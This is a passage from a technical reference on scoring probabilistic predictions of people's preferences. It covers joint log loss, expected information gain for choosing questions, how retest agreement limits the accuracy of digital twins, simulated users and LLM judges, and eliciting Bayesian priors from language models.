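0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If Nina had said no, her probability would have been 0.18. Oskar's probability stays at 0.5 whatever he answers. The predictor's uncertainty about Nina is mostly ignorance, which machine-learning researchers call epistemic uncertainty. Its uncertainty about Oskar is response noise, or aleatoric uncertainty.

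The difference matters even if the app never asks either of them anything. Suppose it sends each user three columns and succeeds if the user likes at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, for Oskar but only 0.635 for Nina, because if she dislikes one column, she probably dislikes them all. The probability for each single column is 0.5 in both cases, so the app can't work out these figures from single predictions.

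Oskar's answers might still follow a pattern that the predictor can't represent, like Marta's habit of choosing articles with maps. Asking him the same questions again would reveal such a pattern, because his answers would not change.

### Scoring answers jointly

Suppose an evaluator has two predictors for users like Nina. One uses the correct two-type model, and the other treats her as indifferent, like Oskar. If they state all their predictions in advance, both give 0.5 for every column, so every score in this reference is the same for both.

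To separate them, the evaluator asks for a prediction of the first answer, reveals that answer, and then asks for a prediction of the second. The log losses are added:

joint log loss = −ln P(first answer) − ln P(second answer, given the first)

This total is also minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the two answers together. Those joint probabilities differ:

| Nina's two answers | Two-type model | Indifferent model |
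|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Yes, no | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| No, yes | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| No, no | 0.41 | 0.25 |

When the two-type model is true, its expected log loss is 0.693 for the first answer and 0.471 for the second, a total of 1.16 nats. The indifferent model's expected loss is 0.693 for each answer, a total of 1.39. If Nina were really indifferent, the two-type model would score worse, at 1.65, because its prediction for the second answer would depend on the first, which contained no information about it. With ten answers, when the two-type model is true, the expected totals are 3.94 for the two-type model and 6.93 for the indifferent model, so a typical set of ten answers is about 20 times as probable under the two-type model as under the indifferent one.

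For Marta's ten pairs, the evaluator would score the language model's prediction for the first pair, add her choice to the transcript, ask the model about the second pair, and so on. This takes ten calls to the model, the same as asking about each pair separately. A predictor that follows the rules of probability gets the same total in any order, but a language model's total may depend on the order, so it is safer to average the totals over a few random orders.

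Joint scoring works well for comparing models of the person, but poorly for comparing interviews. Suppose one interview establishes Nina's type with certainty and another reveals nothing. If the predictor states all ten predictions in advance, the total log loss is 3.68 lower after the useful interview than after the useless one. With joint scoring, it is only 0.69 lower, because after the useless interview the predictor learns her type from the first few test answers. The evaluator should therefore compare interviews on predictions made before any test answer is revealed.

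### What tests of joint prediction have found

*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem with two coins. One is fair, and the other always lands the same way, but nobody knows which way. A single toss of either has a 50% chance of heads. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should toss the second coin first, because one toss shows whether to keep using it.

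The researchers then tested seven ways of training neural networks on artificial yes-or-no problems. Because they had generated the data, they could subtract the log loss of a predictor that knew the true probabilities from each method's loss, so a perfect score is zero. The table shows four of the methods.

| Method | Accuracy | Excess log loss, one answer | Excess log loss, ten answers jointly |
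|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 79.0% | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.122 | 0.947 |

An ensemble averages the predictions of networks trained from different random starting points. Prior functions are fixed random functions added to each network to keep the networks' predictions different where there is little data. They made almost no difference to predictions of single answers, but removed about a quarter of the excess loss when ten answers were predicted jointly. Without prior functions, the ensemble did hardly better than a single network, which treats the answers as independent and so has a joint loss roughly ten times its loss on one answer. Langevin sampling, which draws many networks in proportion to their plausibility, did best but needed far more computing power.

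Osband and colleagues also had the methods choose repeatedly among 1,000 actions and learn from the results. They left out Langevin sampling because it required too much computation. The reward a method lost over 50,000 choices correlated strongly with its joint score but not significantly with its single-answer score. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021) support this with theory in *From Predictions to Decisions*, showing that a broad class of decision problems requires accurate joint predictions, including problems where a system picks a combination of items, as in the example of the three columns.

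*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021), by several of the same researchers, reports a similar pattern on the testbed. After tuning, all the methods did about equally well on single answers, but adding a small network called an epinet improved joint predictions with less computation than the alternatives. All of these experiments used artificial data, so they are evidence about the scores more than about people. They show that a method can score as well as any other on single answers and still be much worse at representing what remains unknown.

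### Expected information gain

Only Nina is worth questioning about opinion columns. Expected information gain, which OPEN uses to choose its questions, measures this as the expected fall in uncertainty about some quantity Z:

expected information gain = H(Z) − average over possible answers of H(Z, given the answer)

H is the entropy, which is the expected log loss of a predictor that states the correct probabilities. The average weights each answer by its probability. If Z is Nina's type, the entropy is 0.693 nats before the question. Whatever she answers, one type then has a probability of 0.9 and the entropy falls to 0.325 nats, so the expected information gain is 0.368 nats.

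The same quantity can be calculated the other way round:

expected information gain = H(answer) − average over possible values of Z of H(answer, given Z)

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and the second measures how unpredictable it would still be if Z were known. For Nina, the gain is again 0.693 − 0.325. Learning more about Oskar would not make his answer more predictable, so his gain is 0.693 − 0.693, or zero.

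The gain also depends on Z. If the app only wants to predict Nina's answer to one further column, asking the first question lowers the expected log loss by 0.222 nats. That is less than 0.368 because her answer would be partly unpredictable even if the app knew her type.

### Choosing questions with a language model

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, chose a language model's questions by expected information gain. They illustrate the method with a game of 20 Questions in which the player already knows that the target is a man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, which would fall to 0.17 if the player knew who the person was, so the gain is 0.80. The answer to a question about whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but knowing his identity would reduce it only to 0.88, so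 the gain is 0.01.

Earlier systems generally assumed that the answer is certain once the target is known. The second term is then zero, and the best question is the one whose answer is hardest to predict. Choudhury and colleagues tested the effect of this assumption by removing the second term from their own method. They used six language models and three sets of 100 targets, and the full method found the target more often in all 18 combinations, by an average of 13 percentage points. With GPT-4o and celebrities as targets, it succeeded in 86% of games, compared with 64% without the second term and 45% when GPT-4o was just asked to come up with good questions. Keeping the second term requires no extra model calls.

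The calculation needs a list of candidates that are still possible, and language models are bad at supplying one. When the researchers drew 200 candidates independently, most were the same few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. GPT-4o-mini also listed women after being told that the target was male. BED-LLM therefore prompts the model for varied batches of candidates, discards those that conflict with earlier answers, and gives the rest equal weight. When the researchers used the model's raw candidates instead, GPT-4o's success rate on celebrities fell from 86% to 52%. Descriptions of Marta written by a language model could also be too alike, and averaging over them would then give probabilities nearly as overconfident as those from a single guess.

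BED-LLM was tested on 200 users with different tastes in film, all simulated by a language model. It asked each user five multiple-choice questions and recommended ten films, which the simulated user rated from 1 to 5. Its films got higher ratings than those from plain prompting, most clearly when the questioner and the simulated user were different kinds of model. The version without the second term was no better than plain prompting. Without that term, a question about ice cream could score well because people's answers vary a great deal, even though the answers don't help predict taste in films.

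These ratings measure the quality of the recommendations but not of the probabilities behind them, and no real people took part. OPEN tracks preferences in a separate Bradley-Terry model to avoid relying on the language model's own uncertainty. Choudhury and colleagues consider this approach good for well-bounded problems but hard to extend to large, complex ones.

### Training on other people's answers

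Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, treat uncertainty about a person as uncertainty about the answers that person has not yet given. They reason that if a predictor could see someone's answers to an endless series of questions, the only uncertainty left would be response noise. A model that can predict those answers in sequence therefore needs no list of possible preferences or other separate description of the person.

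They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on the past answers of many people. Each training text contained one person's questions and answers in random order, and the model learned to predict each answer from those before it. Training minimised the sum of the log losses, which is the joint log loss from Nina's example. A model trained this way on users like her would learn to predict a probability of 0.5 for the first column and 0.82 after a yes.

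| Dataset | Who or what the answers describe | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Respondents to US opinion surveys | 1,498 |
| EEDI | Students on a mathematics tutoring platform | 938 |
| 20 Questions | 800 objects, with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,200 |

OpinionQA is the closest of the three datasets to a test of preferences. The researchers used 70% of the people or objects in each for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

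Each of the 10,000 trials used a random person or object from outside the training data, 20 candidate questions the system could ask, and 5 target questions whose answers it had to predict. The system simulated possible answers to each candidate question, calculated how much they would reduce its uncertainty about the targets, and asked the question with the highest expected information gain. It then added the real answer to its context and repeated the process.

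Wang and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One used Llama without fine-tuning and selected questions at random. The other used in-context tuning, a different way of training the same model to learn from examples, and selected the candidate questions most similar in wording to the targets. The table shows accuracy on the five targets after four questions.

| Method | OpinionQA | EEDI |
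|---|---|---|
| Llama without fine-tuning | 41% | 60% |
| In-context tuning | 50% | 63% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 60% | 68% |

On 20 Questions, the new method reached 74% after four questions. The size of the underlying model mattered, and the same training gave 61% with Llama-3.2-1B and 52% with the much older GPT-2. The number of targets made little difference, and more candidate questions helped slightly.

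The proper scores, like accuracy, favoured the new method. It had lower perplexity than in-context tuning on all three datasets, and its Brier scores showed a similar advantage. The researchers used reliability diagrams and calibration error to check calibration after one, four and eight questions. The model's predicted probabilities stayed close to the observed frequencies on all three datasets, and its average confidence rose with its accuracy. The rise in both is good evidence of learning, because an uninformative interview can raise confidence but not accuracy.

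Still, the table overstates how much the choice of questions matters, because the three methods also differ in their training. Fine-tuning also taught the model how people in general answer, and the study has no base-rate predictor to show how well that knowledge alone would predict a person's answers. The steady improvement as more answers came in is better evidence that the model was learning about the individual.

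### Rare answers

A cleaner test kept the fine-tuned model the same and changed only how it chose questions. Choosing them by expected information gain beat choosing them at random on all three datasets. A separate analysis covered only targets where fewer than 30% of the population gave the same answer as the person. On EEDI and 20 Questions, the percentage gain in accuracy over random questions was more than ten times as large for these targets as for all targets. On OpinionQA, it was five times as large.

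A plausible reason for this is that if nearly everyone gets a fractions question right, the model can predict most students' answers well without a question about fractions. Only a targeted question will reveal the student who struggles with them. But the multiples are also partly a matter of arithmetic, because the gains are relative. Accuracy on rare answers is likely to start low, and a rise of two percentage points is a 20% gain from 10% but only about a 3% gain from 60%.

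Choosing only the best next question can miss one that reveals little by itself but makes a later question more useful. The researchers also tried simulating several questions and answers in advance, which beat this one-step method in every comparison. However, the one-step method is guaranteed to collect at least 63% of the information that the best possible set of questions would, if each extra question is worth less the more the system already knows. Wang and colleagues saw these diminishing returns in their results, but a trained model isn't guaranteed to show them.

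The benefit depends on the quality of the probabilities. On 20 Questions, the researchers let Llama choose questions by expected information gain without any fine-tuning. On the rare answers, its accuracy after three questions was almost 15% lower than with random questions. In-context tuning gained almost nothing from choosing questions this way. Expected information gain is calculated entirely from the model's own predictions, so if they are wrong about what an answer would reveal, the system will ask the wrong questions. An evaluator should therefore check a predictor's log loss and calibration on other people's answers before letting it choose what to ask Marta.

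## How well anyone could predict answers that people change

Because of response noise, even a predictor that used Marta's exact probabilities would sometimes be wrong, so 100% accuracy is the wrong standard for most preference questions.

Researchers estimate how often people change their answers by asking some questions twice. Retest agreement is the share of questions a person answers the same way both times. Some studies divide a predictor's accuracy by retest agreement and call the result normalised accuracy. A predictor that is right 72% of the time, tested on people who repeat 80% of their answers, has a normalised accuracy of 90%. On yes-or-no questions, a predictor can be right more often than people repeat their answers, so retest agreement is not the highest accuracy anyone could reach, as this method assumes.

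### Digital twins and the retest benchmark

The best-known normalised figures come from digital twins, which are language-model simulations of particular people. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI to interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes and circumstances, twice, about two weeks apart. From each interview, a language model predicted the person's first set of answers. A prediction counted as right only if it matched the answer exactly.

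The headline result in 2024 was 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) stresses that this figure is normalised and is not the share of answers the model got right. In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and moved the raw accuracy into the main text. They scored 150 questions after removing 27 that nearly duplicated interview questions. Keeping those 27 would have raised the interview simulation's accuracy from 69.4% to 72.4%. The last column below shows each average divided by the retest agreement of 79.5%.

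| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35.0% | 44% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% on the normalised scale without any knowledge of the individual. A score such as 85% is therefore much further from complete knowledge of the person than it sounds.

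*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a public dataset built for the same purpose. Its 2,058 US participants answered 500 questions over three sessions and repeated 88 of them in a fourth, two weeks after the third. The 88 questions covered 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on biased judgement, plus a survey about buying products at different prices. GPT-4.1 mini predicted these answers from each person's other answers with 71.7% accuracy. The participants' own test-retest accuracy was 81.7%, and dividing the model's accuracy by it gives about 87.7%. Random guessing scored 59.2%, or 72% after the same division.

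Changing the model or the prompt made little difference. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, repeated the 17 tasks with six other models and got between 67.8% and 72.0%.

### Why the ratio can exceed one

According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), a normalised accuracy of 1.0 means that the simulation matches the participant's own consistency two weeks later. That sounds like a maximum. To see why it isn't, suppose that Marta says yes to an article with probability q each time she is asked, and that her second answer doesn't depend on her first. She repeats herself if she says yes twice or no twice, so her retest agreement r is:

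r = q² + (1 − q)²

Suppose a person answers yes to a question with probability q = 0.7, independently each time. The probability r that two of their answers match is 0.49 + 0.09, or 0.58. A predictor that knows q and always says yes is right 70% of the time. Its normalised accuracy, which is its accuracy divided by r, is 0.70 / 0.58, or 1.21.

Retest agreement measures how well Marta's first answer predicts her second. Her first answer is a single draw, and 30% of the time it is the one she gives less often. A predictor that knows how often she gives each answer does better by always choosing the more likely one. On yes-or-no questions, the ratio of this predictor's accuracy to retest agreement is at most about 1.21, when q, the probability of her more common answer, is near 0.7. The ratio falls to 1 when she always gives the same answer or is equally likely to give either.

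Retest agreement, r, equals the expected p(correct) of a predictor who reports honest probabilities, which was 0.58 in the earlier example with the same q. Retest agreement doesn't set an upper limit on accuracy.

The same effect appears when researchers test a model against annotators who disagree. For a tutoring benchmark in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, two authors read descriptions of students and judged which of two tutors' answers each student would prefer. They agreed with each other on 69.6% of 204 comparisons, while a language-model judge agreed with one of them on 74.0% and with the other on 73.0%. The judge's average agreement with the authors was 3.9 percentage points higher than their agreement with each other, but the 95% interval ran from −2.5 to 10.0, so the difference may be due to chance. Even a real difference would not show that the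 model understood the students better than the authors did. If both authors tend to prefer the same answer but sometimes randomly choose the other, a judge that always picks the answer they tend to prefer will agree with each author more often than the authors agree with each other.

### What retest agreement determines

For a yes-or-no question, the best possible expected Brier score is q × (1 − q). Multiplying out the formula for r gives 1 − 2 × q × (1 − q), so:

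lowest Brier score = (1 − r) / 2

The relation between retest agreement and the lowest possible Brier score is linear, so it also holds for averages over many questions and people, however their inconsistency is distributed. An evaluator can therefore calculate the lowest possible average Brier score exactly from the average retest agreement.

Accuracy is less simple. For a single question, the probability of the more likely answer is:

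highest accuracy = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

This formula is a curve, so two sets of questions with the same average r can have different average ceilings. The average ceiling is between the average r and the value the formula gives for it. Suppose people repeat 82% of their answers. In one extreme case, they give their usual answer to every question 90% of the time. In the other, they never change their answers to 64% of the questions and answer the remaining 36% as if by tossing a coin.

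| | Every question 90/10 | 64% fixed, 36% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Retest agreement | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Lowest Brier score | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Highest accuracy | 90% | 82% |
| Lowest log loss (nats) | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Every other pattern with the same retest agreement falls between these two. A predictor with 82% accuracy might have reached the limit or be eight points short of it.

Asking a third time would not narrow the range, because people would give the same answer all three times on 73% of questions in both cases. Asking a fourth time would help only slightly. All four answers would match on 65.6% of questions in the first case and 68.5% in the second, so telling the two cases apart would take a large study.

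With more than two options, r is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the options. The lowest expected Brier score, on the scale from 0 to 2, is 1 − r, and the highest possible accuracy is between r and √r. For the General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues used, r was 0.795, so the highest possible accuracy is between 79.5% and 89.2%. Their best simulation that was not trained on other participants reached 72.8%, about 7 to 16 percentage points below that limit.

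A better summary than normalised accuracy also takes account of what a predictor could achieve without knowing the person. The economists Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed such a measure for economic models and called it completeness. It is a skill score in which the lowest possible error takes the place of a perfect score:

completeness = (baseline error − predictor's error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

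Guessing the sample's most common answer was right 59.3% of the time. With that as the baseline, the simulation's 72.8% accuracy gives a completeness of 67% with the lower ceiling and 45% with the higher one. The normalised figure was 92%.

The Brier score avoids this range, because retest agreement fixes its lowest value. Calculating completeness this way requires the predictor's Brier score, the Brier score of a base-rate predictor on the same answers, and the retest agreement. Park and colleagues collected suitable data for 200 participants by asking the model for the probability of every answer option.

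### Memory, mood and changed opinions

These formulas assume that the person's preferences stay the same and that the two answers are otherwise independent. The second assumption fails when people remember their first answers. Suppose Marta has a 0.7 probability of saying yes to each article, but the second time she remembers 40% of her answers and repeats them. Her retest agreement rises from 0.58 to 0.75, and the formula gives a lowest Brier score of 0.13. The best expected score on her first answers is still 0.21, so a predictor that correctly gave 0.7 for every article would wrongly appear to have room for improvement.

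Changed opinions have the opposite effect, making the formula's lowest Brier score too high. Suppose Marta has a firm view on every article but changes her mind about 10% of them between the two sessions. The formula gives a lowest score of 0.05, although a predictor that knew her first-day views could have scored zero. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) therefore treats human retest figures as a lower bound on how reliable people's answers are.

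A longer gap between sessions weakens memory but gives opinions more time to change. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with reliability estimates from General Social Survey panels, whose waves were two years apart. Reliability was higher in the two-week retest for 108 of 131 questions. They expected this because few attitudes should change in two weeks. Better memory of the first session would also help explain it.

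Answers from the same day can also have something in common, such as a passing mood or a recent news story. Park and colleagues scored the same predictions against both sets of answers:

| Basis of the prediction | First session | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 70.7% |

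Predictions from demographics scored almost as well against the later answers, but the combined simulation scored two points lower. Some of what it had learned from the first session was no longer true two weeks later, or had applied only to that day. The later answers are the better test if Marta's app will choose articles next month.

An evaluator who adds a retest should swap the order of the options the second time, so that a habit of picking the first option doesn't count as a stable preference. The retest should also include many repeated questions. With 100 independent repeats and a true agreement rate of 0.82, the standard error of the measured rate is nearly four percentage points, enough to move the estimated Brier limit from 0.09 to 0.07 or 0.11.

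### When accuracy means closeness

In Twin-2K-500, accuracy means an exact match only for yes-or-no questions. For ratings and amounts, Toubia and colleagues used:

closeness = 1 − |predicted answer − actual answer| / range of the scale

If Marta rates an article 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin predicts 5, the closeness is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Someone whose answers on this scale always change by one point between sessions would have a retest closeness of 0.83 but an exact agreement of zero. The retest figure of 81.7% measures closeness, so it isn't a value of r and doesn't imply a lowest Brier score of 0.09.

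The single prediction with the highest average closeness is the person's median answer. The average distance between two of a person's answers is at least the average distance from one answer to the median, and at most twice that. So if the retest closeness is c, the highest possible closeness is between c and (1 + c) / 2. For Twin-2K-500, that is between 81.7% and 90.9%, under the same assumptions about independence and stable preferences.

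The larger problem is that predictions near the middle of the scale are never far wrong. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games with real money, such as deciding how much of $5 to give to a stranger. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave a mean error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the participants' own retest error was 0.21. Subtracting each error from 1 gives closeness scores of 0.72 and 0.79, so a predictor that treats everyone alike gets 91% of the participants' own score. The simulation that used both interviews and surveys had an error of 0.29, slightly worse than predicting the average.

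In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) show how misleading closeness between predicted and actual answers can be. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants to join 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article. They then varied the information they gave the language model about each person.

| Information about the person | Closeness | Correlation with the person's answers |
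|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than others were also predicted to give higher ones. It improved with the full set of answers, so these did contain information about individuals, but it was still weak. Closeness rose only from 0.746 to 0.748, which was not statistically significant. Zhang and Ma found the same combination on the original 17 tasks, where most correlations for single questions were below 0.30.

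A simulation, like a prediction of market shares, can be right about a group and wrong about the individuals in it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling predictions among the participants could leave the distribution of answers and the average effect of an experiment unchanged.

Correlations need a different correction for inconsistency. In classical test theory, the highest possible correlation with a person's answers is the square root of the retest correlation. On ordered questions in the General Social Survey, the retest correlation was 0.76, so the highest possible correlation was 0.87. Park and colleagues' combined simulation had a correlation of 0.64. They used Spearman's correction, which divides by square roots and also adjusts for variation between runs of the simulation, and got 0.74. Dividing 0.64 by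 the retest correlation of 0.76 would have given 0.84.

### Simulated users as ground truth

Some studies replace the people with language models that play users, as the GATE researchers did in one of their checks. Researchers can easily ask a simulated user the same question many times. They can then treat its choice probabilities as the truth and calculate the lowest possible log loss from them. But these probabilities describe the model rather than a real person, and they depend on how the researchers estimated them.

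The tutoring benchmark in *Online LLM Personalization* shows both problems. For each simulated student and pair of answers, the judge model received four versions of the question, covering both orders of the answers and both ways of labelling them A and B, and chose four times per version. The researchers smoothed each set of four choices separately, using the rule that caps probabilities at 0.9, then averaged the four results as log odds. The probability was therefore 0.9 even when all 16 choices were the same, as they were for 38% to 41% of the pairs. Smoothing all 16 choices together would have given 0.97.

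The benchmark then draws each student's choice at random from the stored probability. When a judge chose the same answer 16 times out of 16, the corresponding student still picks the other answer a tenth of the time, so retest agreement is 0.82. If an evaluator scored predictions of these choices by log loss, a predictor that gave the judge's answer 99% would have an average loss of 0.47, and one that gave it 90% would have an average loss of 0.33. The 99% prediction might well be closer to how the judge behaves, but it would have the higher loss because of the smoothing.

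Probabilities near 50% are just as hard to interpret. They could mean that the student likes both answers equally, or that the judge favoured whichever answer came first. The judge was biased towards the first answer, and it favoured the same tutor in all four versions of the question for only 54% or 55% of pairs. Averaging over the two orders cancels a constant bias, but when the judge's choice flips with the order, the average is still near 50%, as it would be if the student liked both answers equally.

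The judge was also overconfident over part of its range. When it gave an answer a probability between 70% and 90% (80% on average), the two authors chose that answer 66% of the time. A second judge, from a different developer, agreed with the first on 81.4% of the comparisons, more often than the two authors agreed with each other. Language models may share tendencies that people don't have, so a language-model predictor could score better against a simulated user than it would against Marta. The researchers built a second version of the benchmark with the other judge, which shows whether a result depends on the choice of model, but testing whether the result holds for people requires real people's answers.

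Simulated users can also be too inconsistent. Bang and colleagues studied common ways of making simulated survey respondents more varied, such as adding randomness, inventing life stories or telling the model to avoid stereotypes. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, these methods made each respondent answer more randomly. The correlation between a respondent's answers on two occasions fell to 33–59% of the correlation for humans over ten days. Even a good predictor would score badly on such users.

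To fix this, they gave each simulated person stable views that differ from that person's party line, then sharpened the answer probabilities by raising them to a power and rescaling them to sum to one. Squaring, for example, turns 70% and 30% into 84% and 16%, which raises retest agreement from 0.58 to 0.74. On the same survey, their method brought consistency to 95% of the human level.

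## Comparing elicitation methods when the scores disagree

Suppose one method predicts Marta's choices correctly more often and another has the lower log loss. The evaluator needs to know why the scores disagree before picking a method for her app. Arcanjo and colleagues' results are useful here because they include accuracy and log loss for eight methods on seven choice datasets, with 100 test users in each.

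### How Agentic-Priors works

Before a new user has made any choices, a Bayesian predictor has only its prior, a starting estimate of the user's weights and of how far off that estimate might be. Analysts usually derive the prior from other people's choices, but a new product has no such data. Arcanjo and colleagues propose Agentic-Priors, a method that derives the prior from a language model.

A language model has little basis for stating weights directly, because utility has no natural unit. The researchers therefore ask it for trade-offs, in money where possible. One of their datasets is Swissmetro, a survey about a proposed high-speed underground railway in Switzerland. They describe a traveller in the prompt and ask how many francs that person would pay to save an hour. They also ask how much extra the person would pay to go by ordinary train, or by car, if the journey took as long and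 cost as much as it would on Swissmetro. A formula turns the value of an hour into a weight:

time weight per minute = cost weight per franc × (francs per hour / 60)

At 60 francs an hour, a minute matters as much as a franc. The method then rescales each weight to show the effect of a difference of one standard deviation in that attribute across the survey options, with the cost weight fixed at −1. If the standard deviations were 50 francs for cost and 60 minutes for time, the time weight would be −60/50, or −1.2.

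These weights are the centre of the prior. The method places a normal distribution around each one, with a standard deviation of 1 for every attribute and dataset. The user's own choices then shift and narrow the distributions, and the predictor averages over the weights that remain plausible.

Arcanjo and colleagues tested one prompt that included details about the user, such as age, income and the purpose of the trip, and another that described only the task. Their main language model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model.

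### The competing methods

The uninformed prior has the same spread as Agentic-Priors but is centred on zero, so comparing the two isolates how much the language model's estimates help.

AutoElicit, which Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) designed mainly for medical prediction, also uses a language model. They asked the language model for the mean and standard deviation of each weight, repeated the request with 100 rewordings of the task description, and combined the answers into a prior. On private data about urinary tract infections in people with dementia, a prediction model that started from this prior needed about 15 labelled examples to match the peak accuracy of one that started from an uninformed prior, and reached it 220 days earlier in the study. Capstick and colleagues scored yes-or-no predictions mainly by accuracy, which is weak evidence about the quality of the probabilities.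 Arcanjo and colleagues wrote a new prompt template so that AutoElicit could handle choices.

A third alternative has the language model predict choices directly, from the user's details and any earlier choices.

The survey-based model is a hierarchical Bayes model fitted to the choices of everyone outside the test group. It estimates the average weights and how much they vary from person to person, and uses both as the prior for a new user. It needs data that the other methods don't, so it serves as a benchmark.

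The table shows accuracy and log loss before any of the test user's choices are known.

| Method | Credit cards | Chinese cars | Swissmetro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed prior | 51.0% / 0.693 | 36.3% / 1.100 | 25.8% / 1.092 |
| AutoElicit | 66.1% / 0.758 | 46.0% / 1.313 | 69.3% / 0.821 |
| Agentic-Priors, task only | 65.9% / 0.666 | 44.6% / 1.077 | 55.8% / 0.969 |
| Agentic-Priors, with user details | 62.7% / 0.672 | 43.6% / 1.150 | 62.5% / 0.853 |
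| Survey-based model | 74.1% / 0.549 | 50.5% / 0.985 | 68.5% / 0.753 |

### Why the scores disagree

On credit cards, AutoElicit predicts the customer's choice correctly 66.1% of the time, 15 percentage points more often than the uninformed prior, but its log loss of 0.758 is worse. A predictor with the same accuracy that always gave its predicted option a probability of 66% would have a log loss of 0.64. At 80%, its log loss would be 0.693, the same as giving each option 50%. At about 85%, it would match AutoElicit's 0.758. AutoElicit's actual probabilities vary from one pair of offers to the next, but on the whole they are too extreme.

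More generally, when a method's log loss is worse than that of giving every option the same probability, moving all its probabilities towards equality would improve the score. A log loss better than that is harder to interpret. Agentic-Priors without user details scored 0.666 on credit cards, and a predictor with the same accuracy could get that score by always giving its chosen option a 55% probability or always giving it 76%. A reliability diagram would show whether the method was underconfident or overconfident.

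The Chinese car buyers chose among three vehicles, so equal probabilities give a log loss of 1.099. With user details, Agentic-Priors was 7 points more accurate than the uninformed prior, but its log loss was worse, at 1.150 against 1.100. Choices this hard to predict leave little room to improve on equal probabilities. A predictor that is right 43.6% of the time, always gives its top choice 44% and splits the rest evenly has a log loss of 1.076. If it gave its top choice more than about 54%, it would do worse than equal probabilities, and at about 63% its log loss would be 1.150.

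The evidence that accuracy improved is much stronger (p = 0.005 after correction for multiple tests) than the evidence that log loss got worse (p = 1.000). On credit cards, Agentic-Priors with user details beat the uninformed prior by only 0.020 in log loss, but this smaller difference was significant because it was more consistent across users. Arcanjo and colleagues did not test AutoElicit against the uninformed prior directly.

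On Swissmetro, AutoElicit matches the survey-based model in accuracy but has a worse log loss, 0.821 against 0.753. Overconfidence is not the obvious explanation, because a predictor that always gave 69% to its top choice among three options would score about 0.83. The survey-based model does better than that by varying its confidence. Its spread helps because it can be wide for weights on which travellers differ and narrow for weights on which they agree.

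Arcanjo and colleagues measured the effect of spread by keeping the survey-based model's centre and replacing its spread with the fixed one from Agentic-Priors.

| Dataset | Survey's own spread | Fixed spread |
|---|---|---|
| Swissmetro | 68.5% / 0.753 | 68.8% / 0.845 |
| London trips | 71.1% / 0.762 | 72.3% / 0.915 |

The swap barely changed accuracy but raised log loss by more than the gap between AutoElicit and the survey-based model on Swissmetro. Spread alone could therefore explain that gap, although the researchers did not try the swap on AutoElicit.

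A spread taken from real people can make a prior worse. When Arcanjo and colleagues gave the survey's spread to Agentic-Priors, its log loss on Swissmetro worsened from 0.853 to 0.898. The survey's spread describes how far people are from the true average, not how far the language model's guess is from it.

The size of the weights also affects log loss more than accuracy. Arcanjo and colleagues repeated the Swissmetro test with seven other language models. Six came within 2 points of Qwen3-32B's accuracy, but their log losses were up to 0.10 worse. The seventh, Gemma-3-12B, gave implausibly large sums of money, which became implausibly large weights. Its accuracy fell by only 5 points, but its log loss rose from 0.853 to 1.950.

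### Spread and the speed of learning

A prior's spread also determines how much each new choice changes the predictions. Suppose the prior for Marta's weight on science has a mean of 1, but her first six choices alone give an estimate of −1 with a standard error of 0.8. If both are roughly normal, the updated estimate is an average of the two, each weighted by one over its variance. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, the estimate falls to −0.22. If it is 1/16, the estimate falls only to 0.99, so her choices barely change the predictions.

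Arcanjo and colleagues found this problem when they asked the language model for a plausible range around each trade-off. The table shows accuracy and log loss on Swissmetro for four ways of setting the spread.

| Spread of the prior | Before any choices | After six choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges stated by the model | 66.5% / 0.883 | 70.1% / 0.842 |
| Stated ranges, 16 times wider | 54.7% / 0.975 | 72.8% / 0.618 |
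| Variation among eight repeated answers | 70.1% / 0.821 | 72.1% / 0.765 |
| Fixed at 1 | 62.5% / 0.853 | 72.4% / 0.624 |

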